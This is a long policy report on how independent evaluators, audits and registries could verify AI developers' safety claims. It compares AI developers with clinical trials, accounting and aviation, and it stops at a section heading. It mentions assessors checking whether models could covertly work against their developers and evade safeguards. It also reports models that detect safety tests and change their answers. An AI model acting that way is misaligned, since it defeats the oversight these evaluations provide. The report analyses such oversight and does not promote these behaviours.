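On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about releases, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. If they can publish their findings, those who score whether companies follow through on published practices would have much of the evidence they now lack.

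Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that condition, because it and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

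METR, a non-profit, was in talks to take part using its own money. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Even so, critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

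- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

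Transluce's work may be the most useful to an index that grades evaluations, because it concerns the quality of tests that outsiders otherwise know only from OpenAI's descriptions.

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from different stages of training. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice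 of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

The restrictions on interviews are probably the more serious gap for now. Brundage and colleagues make interviews across several teams part of moderate assurance, which they thought achievable in 2026, but reserve continuous access to internal messages for high assurance.

Interviews are also less useful if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

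### Who decides what evaluators publish

An index can use only what evaluators are free to publish. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

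Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

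The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, gives some idea of what to expect from independent checks. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its emphasis and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Their report is still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, but an index that relied on it should mention the redactions.

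### Audit laws and the White House accord

Some lawmakers want governments to authorise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. The government would set an acceptable level of risk, and these bodies would work out how developers could stay below it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate such bodies and given developers a defence in some lawsuits if their models were certified.

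A verification organisation would see whatever the law or its contract allowed, and developers would probably pay for its work. The public might learn only whether a developer held a certificate. An index could record who issued the certificate, what it covered and when it expired. Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit.

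AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An index could use such a register when deciding how much weight to give an auditor's findings. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so an index can't rely on their results before then.

At the federal level, companies have made only a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. As Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a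 testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Until companies name their auditors and publish what those auditors examined, an index can record the accord only as another commitment.

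Five of the nine developers in the latest AI Safety Index signed the accord. Mistral and the three Chinese developers did not, so an index that relied on the accord's audits would have no information about them.

### Slow, costly and open to capture

Critics of the strict rule argue that audits are too slow. A moderate-assurance audit takes months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two months after GPT-5.6. An index that waited for audits would often rank models that developers had already replaced.

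Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for systems that change daily. An audit's conclusion would expire when the model or its safeguards changed materially. This approach would work well for records such as whistleblowing policies, but much of the monitoring needed for models doesn't exist yet.

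Audits are also expensive. At $1 million or more each, moderate-assurance audits of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index would cost at least $9 million, whereas language models can score documentation for almost nothing. The largest developers can easily afford an audit, but a small developer may not be able to, and a strict audit requirement would then exclude it from the ranking however careful it was.

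Confidentiality limits what readers gain from an audit, because they would usually see only a summary and have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is still an improvement if the auditor is independent enough to have less reason to exaggerate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An auditor may soften a finding to keep its access or win the next contract, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

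Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance and so has a stake in the answer.

Developers can also influence reports in less obvious ways. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible when a finding would help attackers. But if the report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that the developer had missed the problem. An index should ask for both the original finding and the fix.

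Even an honest auditor may be unable to say much about how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A check can therefore confirm that a developer reported its results accurately without showing that the model is safe.

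### Could rankings create demand for audits?

One argument for continuing to rank unchecked claims is that indices could encourage more developers to get audited. A developer has more reason to pay for an audit if it improves a score that customers and journalists read. An index that ranks nobody until audits are common loses that influence.

Ranking only audited developers also creates a loophole, because a developer that expects a bad result can refuse the audit and go unranked. Giving it a visible zero for independent checking would put more pressure on it.

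If an index rewards audits, developers may buy the cheapest one that earns the point. Brundage and colleagues want watchdogs to assess the audits as well. An index could now adopt their suggested criteria, which include whether a report gives enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

Because so few audits are available, giving less weight to unchecked claims is more practical than refusing to rank them. Refusing would make more sense for a few high-stakes claims, such as a developer's statement that its model is below a danger threshold.

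### Scoring the check separately from the claim

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model completed 3 of 50 difficult hacking tasks. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes 10. An index could give this evaluation two scores. The claim score, out of 10, would rate the evaluation as described, including whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the testers tried seriously to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose reviewers give it an 8.

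The checking score would show how far an independent party had confirmed the result. It could use the four assurance levels, plus a zero for unchecked claims. Those levels describe audits of systems and companies, so the index would have to state that its score applies to a single evaluation.

| What the independent party did | Checking score | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | Whether the developer ran the test as described |
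| Ran its own hacking tests on the model for three weeks | 1 | Whether the figure of 3 out of 50 is right |
| Repeated a sample of the 50 tasks, read the logs and confirmed that the developer released the same model | 2 | The tasks outside the sample, and deliberate deception |
| Had continuous access to all of the developer's models and test records | 3 | Sophisticated deception |
| Verified tamper-evident records of all the developer's computing | 4 | Unknown methods of evasion |

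An index that needs a single number could reduce the claim score according to the level of checking. For example, a claim might keep half its value if unchecked (level 0), three quarters after a limited check (level 1) and all of it after a moderate check (level 2) or above. The hacking evaluation, worth eight points in full, would then earn four if unchecked and lose to a rival's weaker evaluation that was worth six and had passed a moderate check. The stronger evaluation would win only if unchecked claims kept more than three quarters of their value (8 × 0.75 = 6).

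There is no objectively correct reduction, so the index should publish both scores and let readers choose their own.

The checking score shouldn't depend on whether the result was good. If the auditor repeated all 50 tasks and the model completed 14, the checking score would be at least 2, but the claim score should fall sharply because the developer's figure was wrong and the model had crossed the threshold. If the scores were merged from the start, a developer could gain points for commissioning an audit that it then failed.

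The index could give full credit to claims that count against the developer's interests. A developer has little reason to invent an unwelcome result, such as its model completing 14 tasks, and halving the credit for reporting one would discourage candour.

The checker may also have confirmed a number from a badly chosen test. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Chowdhury's complaint at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Repeating the developer's 50 tasks checks only the grading. Reviewers would still have to consider the choice of tasks when setting the claim score, and an auditor who designed new tasks would provide better evidence than one who repeated the old ones.

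Each checking score should include a date and the model version, and it should expire when the developer replaces that version. The index should name the checker and state who chose it, who paid it and who could change its report. Readers may reasonably give more weight to a moderate check by a self-funded non-profit than to the same check by a consulting company that does other business with the developer.

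## How far AI developers' records can be checked, compared with other sectors

Even a well-paid, independent auditor can't confirm much if the developer holds the only copy of the evidence, or if nobody outside knows which tests it ran. Some industries' records are far easier to check than others. Four questions help to explain the differences:

1. Does someone else hold a copy? If not, the organisation can alter or lose the evidence without anyone noticing.
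2. Is there a known list of what the organisation should have reported? Without one, outsiders can't tell a clean record from an incomplete one.
3. Can an outsider repeat the result? If not, readers have to take it on trust.
4. Does anyone punish a false entry? If not, an organisation risks little by exaggerating.

### How a registry makes missing results countable

Clinical trials show how a public list of studies helps outsiders notice missing results. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, enters the design and dates in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry of medical studies. Under a 2007 law, sponsors of certain trials must also post results there within a year of taking the last measurement of the main outcome. Anyone can therefore see when those results are overdue.

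In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the registry to check every trial they could identify as legally due to report results. They downloaded all the registry's entries on 16 September 2019 and removed the trials that didn't have to report or weren't yet due.

| Step | Trials |
| --- | --- |
| All trials in the registry | 316,342 |
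| Outside the law's reporting rules | 294,817 |
| Covered, but not yet due | 16,650 |
| Due, but with official permission to delay | 666 |
| Due to report | 4,209 |
| Reported on time | 1,722 (40.9%) |
| Reported late | 964 (22.9%) |
| Not reported | 1,523 (36.2%) |

The researchers didn't need to send sponsors a questionnaire or judge their excuses. They also ran the count on monthly copies of the registry and found that the share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. Companies were more likely to report than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

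The count works partly because each trial has a single sponsor, who is legally responsible for keeping the entry accurate. If a trial looks overdue only because the sponsor entered the wrong date, the sponsor is still in breach. Regulations in force since 2017 also help by defining the covered trials using fields in the registry. Earlier researchers did not have those fields. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported and a 2015 study found 38%, but DeVito and colleagues say both included trials that the law didn't cover. Outsiders had no usable list of covered trials until ten years after the legal duty began.

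The list still has gaps. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered had no results. An independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by the campaign group TranspariMED. The group blames a badly written law, under which the regulator must search each trial's files to establish whether it is covered. The registry also keeps one relevant field confidential for commercial reasons, so DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status depended on it.

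The FDAAA covers only a narrow subgroup of trials, as *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* notes. DeVito's team set up the FDAAA TrialsTracker site to list every overdue trial by sponsor. Like any presence score, the site's count does not measure the quality of the results.

The registry makes breaches easy to find, but enforcement is its weakest point. Sponsors can owe more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no fines. Knowingly submitting false or misleading information is also a violation, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. TranspariMED says the agency has still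 not imposed a fine.

### Accounts, air accidents and food inspections

Audited accounts, accident investigations and food inspections have different strengths.

| Record | Who else holds a copy? | What is the known list? | Can an outsider repeat it? | What happens after a false entry? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical trial registry | The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, and hospitals hold patients' records | Covered trials, with due dates | Yes, by running another trial at great expense | The sponsor can face a fine, but the regulator has not imposed one |
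| Audited accounts | Banks, customers and suppliers | The statements that the law requires each year | Largely, by reworking the ledgers, although estimates may differ | Executives can go to prison |
| Air accident investigation | State investigators hold the wreckage and flight recorders | Accidents that operators must report | Not the crash, but others can re-examine the evidence | Lying to investigators can be a crime |
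| Food inspection | The inspecting authority writes and keeps the record | Registered premises and the inspections due | Only partly, because the kitchen may have changed | The business doesn't write the entry, but it can face a penalty for misleading the inspector |

Each of these checks can still fail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts probably didn't exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for years. A bank's records protect investors only if the auditor gets them directly from the bank.

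In aviation, crashes are hard to hide and authorities have good records of how many airline flights take off, so they can publish a meaningful accident rate. Near misses are harder to count. US pilots and other aviation staff report them voluntarily to a confidential system run by NASA. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes this kind of reporting as mature, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes NASA's warning that the reports can't show how often such events happen.

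A food inspection covers one kitchen on one day, and a stricter inspector might have given it a lower score. Authorities can count overdue inspections but not everyone a restaurant makes ill, because most people with food poisoning never see a doctor. Self-reported figures in other industries, such as American factories' toxic releases, are also unreliable in places.

### The same questions for AI developers

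AI developers' policies are about as easy to check as records in these older sectors, but their staffing, evaluation and incident records are much harder to check.

| Record | Who else holds a copy? | What is the known list? | Can an outsider repeat it? | What happens after a false entry? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | Anyone who archives the text | The ten subjects that California requires | Yes, by reading the same text | California can fine a large developer for a false statement about its compliance |
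| Safety staff | Usually nobody | None | No, because there is no agreed definition | No penalty specific to staffing figures |
| Evaluations | Outside testers, for the tests they ran | Topics that a developer must cover, but not the tests it ran | Sometimes for released models, seldom for unreleased ones | California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Incidents | News organisations, victims and some regulators, each with part of the record | No complete public list | Only if investigators get the logs | California can fine a developer for not reporting a critical incident |

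Published policies are relatively easy to check because the text is the record, and archived copies show what a company has changed. Readers can't tell from the text whether staff follow it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that must publish a framework.

### Who counts as safety staff?

US public companies must state how many people they employ but not how many work on safety, and there is no agreed definition of safety staff. Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people, of whom 60 research how to keep models under control, 80 protect its systems from hackers and 120 investigate misuse by customers. It could truthfully say that 2% of its staff work on safety, counting only the first group, or almost 9%, counting all three. A rival with the same staff that used the broader definition would look more than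 four times as committed to safety as one that used the narrower definition.

An outsider could try to count a developer's safety staff by searching for job titles online, but titles vary and many engineers split their time between safety and other work. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about their safety teams in its survey, and five of the nine answered the latest one. Nobody outside those companies can compare their answers with payroll records. An accountant could check the answers fairly easily if developers agreed on who counts as safety staff and gave access to those records.

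### Evaluations that outsiders can't repeat

AI developers generally don't register their safety tests in advance. A developer could run 40 tests, publish the 25 with reassuring results and leave no sign of the other 15. In a clinical trial registry, the 15 unpublished tests would appear as overdue entries. A reader of a system card can check whether it covers the topics the law requires, but can't find out how many tests the developer left out.

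Published AI test results often lack the details needed to repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report left out at least one basic setting, such as the wording of the prompt or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had each published results, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

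Organisations rarely check each other's benchmark results. In the collection the researchers studied, only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The collection covers benchmarks of many kinds, and people may be more likely to repeat a result they doubt, so this figure isn't an error rate for safety tests. It still shows that a single published score is a weak basis for ranking two developers whose scores are close.

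A result can also be repeatable but misleading. Wan and colleagues found that no company in the Stanford index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. If the answers were in a model's training data, the model will probably score well every time somebody repeats the test.

Outsiders can run their own tests on released models, as Gray Swan does for its tracker, although iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety still comes from developers. For models that the public can't use, outsiders need the developer to give them access. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS, published independent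 evaluations. That is more scrutiny than most models get, but Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk report and relied substantially on its own methods, so other researchers still can't reproduce the safety claims.

### Incidents without a complete list

The best-known public incident databases count different things. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's monitor classes events that led to harm as incidents and events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. Both databases rely on news reports, so neither can include an incident that nobody reported.

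News coverage also favours certain companies and kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large developers from English-speaking countries. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, though this could be partly because journalists watch OpenAI closely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event for a journalist to report.

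People who compile records of AI incidents can remove duplicates and check sources, but they can't recover what nobody disclosed. Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda searched 17 kinds of source for failures and security flaws in AI agents. They found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 24% involved real harm.

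The share of records in the whole registry that involve harm depends on the mix of sources. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures of flaws involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from real-world attacks and failures without an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose from 24% to 40%, so the original figure doesn't show that a quarter of all agent failures are harmful. They say their registry can't provide a failure rate, because it has no figures for how many agents were running.

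Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights in aviation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using different stand-ins for exposure in different domains, and correcting for incidents that reach the databases days or months late. But there is no agreed measure for AI, and the choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures show:

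| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Users | 900 million | 50 million |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 20 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per 100 million users | 3.3 | 20 |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Developer B looks six times worse on incidents per user, but Developer A does on incidents per agent hour. Neither rate would be reliable if one company recorded incidents more thoroughly than the other.

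AI developers probably hold the best records themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable when the reports stay internal. The EU and California now require some developers to report serious incidents to regulators. But California keeps these reports confidential, so the public still can't tell which developers failed to file one.

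### What the AI Safety Index can't verify

The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the high stakes. It also struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control most of the information.

This affects what the index covers as well as how accurate it is. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a reasonable substitute, but a company could analyse those risks well and still have weak defences. The institute also says that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture. Something's absence from an index therefore does not necessarily mean that it matters less.

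The institute also uses investigative journalism, which it says has revealed undisclosed practices, so that it depends less on what companies choose to disclose. A good news story provides an outside check on a company's own account, somewhat as a bank's records do for its finances. However, reporters cover some companies much more closely than others, so a company with no bad press may just have attracted less attention.

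*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar problem when it compared AI incidents with the risks listed in public companies' annual filings for investors. When a filing didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had failed to disclose the cost.

A trial registry avoids some of this confusion because a missing report counts as a failure in itself. DeVito and colleagues could conclude that a sponsor had broken the reporting rule without assessing its drug. An AI index could do the same wherever a developer had a clear duty to publish.

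### Which comparisons are sound?

Readers can safely compare AI developers with other organisations on whether a required document exists and whether it appeared on time. For example, an index could report the share of new models that had a system card on the day of release, next to the share of clinical trials that reported results within a year. Both figures would come from public documents, dates and a list of what was due.

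Compliance rates should be compared only between groups with similar duties. Five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index (56%) have published a safety framework, while trial sponsors had reported 64% of due trials by September 2019. These figures do not show that AI developers comply slightly less often, because all the sponsors had a legal duty to report, but not all nine developers had to publish a framework. With only nine developers, one more framework would also raise the share to 67%.

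Incident rates don't support this kind of comparison. Airlines' accident rates are calculated from a nearly complete count of crashes and a known number of flights, but AI developers have no equivalent counts of incidents and use. There is also no settled rule for which company an AI incident should be assigned to when one company's model runs inside another's product. *Whose Risks Count?* assigns incidents to the companies that provided and deployed the system, leaving out the supplier of the underlying model. Including those suppliers didn't change that study's results, but it could greatly affect a ranking of model developers.

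Safety staffing figures can't be compared across companies until the companies share a definition and someone checks the count. Test results are comparable only under narrow conditions, such as when the same tester runs the same test on several models with the same settings. Comparing the pass rates in two developers' system cards is much riskier. Comparing either rate with a restaurant's hygiene score would be meaningless because they measure different things.

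### Secrecy or technology?

Developers could remove many of these limits by disclosing more. They already know how many safety staff they employ, which tests they ran and with what settings, how many hours their agents worked and which incidents they logged. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends that researchers work with the organisations that deploy AI to get this kind of data, since public databases don't contain it.

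The NeurIPS paper argues that the main obstacle to repeating safety tests is that repetition is optional and has no common standard. Anthropic has shown that a test can be made repeatable, at least for one evaluation, which used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could reproduce it. Pages on the live web could have changed before anyone tried.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing detailed tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could help an attacker, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. But a developer could give a copy of the tests and logs to a government institute or an auditor without publishing them.

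Other limits come from the technology and would remain even if developers disclosed everything. A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it has a 6% chance of completing each of 50 hacking tasks, so that it completes three on average. If the tasks are independent, a repeat of the test would produce between one and six successes about 93% of the time. So if a developer reported three successes and an auditor got five, the auditor would have no reason to accuse the developer of misreporting. Running the test many times reduces this uncertainty but costs more.

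Models that behave differently during tests are harder to check. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. An outsider who repeated such a test perfectly might get the same reassuring result as the developer and learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Restaurants can also clean up for an inspection, but inspectors can arrive unannounced. Testers don't yet have an equally dependable way to keep a model from detecting a test.

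## Studies in which publication was followed by better practice

Even a safety record that anyone can check is of limited use if publishing it doesn't change practice. Researchers have examined whether publication improves practice in hospitals, mines, factories, foreign aid and restaurants. Several studies found improvements, but of different kinds. In some, organisations only disclosed more, while in others they put more effort into safety or harmed fewer people.

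### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparisons between organisations that publish their results and those that don't are hard to interpret, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. The Commonwealth Fund (2013), an American health foundation, summarised a study of physician groups in Wisconsin that belonged to a voluntary consortium for publishing measures of their care. Groups that volunteer probably care more about quality than most, or expect to look good, so any improvement in their care might have happened without publication.

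Comparing the same organisations before and after publication avoids that problem, but those at the bottom of a ranking tend to improve even if nobody reads it. Suppose a hospital normally has about ten serious complications a year but has 16 in the year before a ranking first appears. It ranks near the bottom, and the next year it has 11. Complications may have fallen without its managers changing anything, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more typical one.

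Measurement, publication and ranking also tend to happen together. The hospital might have learned its complication rate from the ranking, in which case a private letter could have had the same effect. To find out what publication adds, researchers need a comparison group of organisations that receive their results privately.

Even a good comparison group doesn't help much if the organisations supply the evidence of their own improvement. It matters who measured the outcome, and whether the outcome was disclosure, effort or safety.

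### Hospitals in Wisconsin

One study did include a group that received its results privately. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care in the Madison area, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin. The report compared each hospital's deaths and complications with the number expected for its patients, in areas such as surgery, cardiac care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them with a band of colour. The Alliance inserted the report into the Madison newspaper, and employers mailed it to their staff.

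Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the other general hospitals in the state. They randomly assigned 98 hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. After they dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data, 115 remained.

About nine months after the public report came out, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve care. *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), their follow-up study of the same hospitals, used two more years of patient data to examine whether maternity care had become safer.

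| Measure | Public report | Private report | No report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement activities in maternity care (of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care (of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | Two thirds of 15 | Almost two thirds of 12 |

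The first three rows measure self-reported effort, and managers whose hospitals had just been rated poorly in the newspaper had a reason to exaggerate. But the three groups gave similar answers about their main priorities, which were pain control, the use of restraints and preventing falls. They differed only on the kinds of care the report covered. If the publicly rated hospitals had simply been more eager to improve, or to impress the researchers, they would probably have claimed more activity in every area.

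The last row measures safety, using state records of hospital stays that an outside company adjusted for how ill the patients were. This is better evidence than the survey, although hospitals still decide how to code each case. When Hibbard and colleagues asked managers of the publicly rated hospitals how their scores would improve, 15% mentioned only changes in coding. Coding probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the hospitals whose maternity ratings improved had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, compared with 2.6 at those whose ratings stayed the same.

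The design's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't choose which hospitals appeared in the public report. The Alliance had worked with those hospitals before and may already have made them more attentive to quality. These hospitals also had more room to improve, since only 5% of them were better than expected in maternity care at the start, compared with 21% of the private group and 26% of the group with no report. Hibbard and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups at the start, but with only 24 hospitals in the public group, they could easily have missed a real difference.

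### Did publication add anything to private feedback?

In a further analysis of the Wisconsin data, adjusted for hospital size, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than the group with no report. The similarity between the public and private groups was mostly due to one large regional hospital, the only one in the public report whose maternity rating got worse.

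When Hibbard and colleagues left that hospital out, the public group improved by 0.69 on their scale, the private group by 0.37 and the group with no report by 0.10. All of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers disclosed the exclusion, but it is hard to justify, because a hospital doing badly after publication is one of the results the study was meant to detect. A cautious conclusion is that measuring performance and telling hospitals about it probably helped, and that publishing it probably helped low scorers more, though the second point is less certain.

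The study also offers evidence about why hospitals might respond to publicity. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before and the year after the report and found no shift towards the better hospitals, contrary to the usual theory that patients will leave a hospital with a bad rating. Even after two years, only 10% of the people who had seen or heard about the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

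People did remember the ratings, however. Before the report came out, 40% of those surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could name one, and two years later 46% could. Almost half had discussed the report with others. Hospital managers seem to have understood this, because they expected the report to affect their hospitals' public image but not their market share.

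Patients in the area couldn't easily switch hospitals, because most doctors worked with only one and switching would have meant changing doctors. Publication might therefore have had a larger effect in a place where patients could move more easily. But none of the area's hospitals was run for profit, and it isn't clear that a company would care as much about its reputation if its customers stayed.

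Managers of the publicly rated hospitals were the most critical of the report. They rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among managers who had received private reports. The hospitals with the lowest scores objected most, and they also did the most to improve. An organisation's complaints about a ranking are therefore poor evidence that it will ignore the ranking.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

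American mining companies offer a much larger test, and their safety records had been public for years. Government inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and issue citations for breaches of safety rules. Since 2000 the agency has posted the results on its website, but few people visit the site, and it lists mines individually, often under the names of subsidiaries. An investor would have had trouble working out the safety record of a company that owned 20 mines.

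In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to include their mines' serious citations, proposed penalties and deaths in those reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the company had to announce it to investors within four business days.

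*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose records appeared in their owners' financial reports with 23,533 other mines. The same inspectors visited both groups, and their agency's website listed both groups' records.

The researchers measured how much more the first group changed than the second. For example, if injuries had fallen by 20% at mines covered by the new rule and by 8% at the others, they would have attributed roughly 12 percentage points of the drop to the rule. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made all mines safer at the same time, such as new equipment.

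Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries per hour worked fell by 13%, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which makes the result more believable, because taking more care underground usually takes time.

### Could the mine results be wrong?

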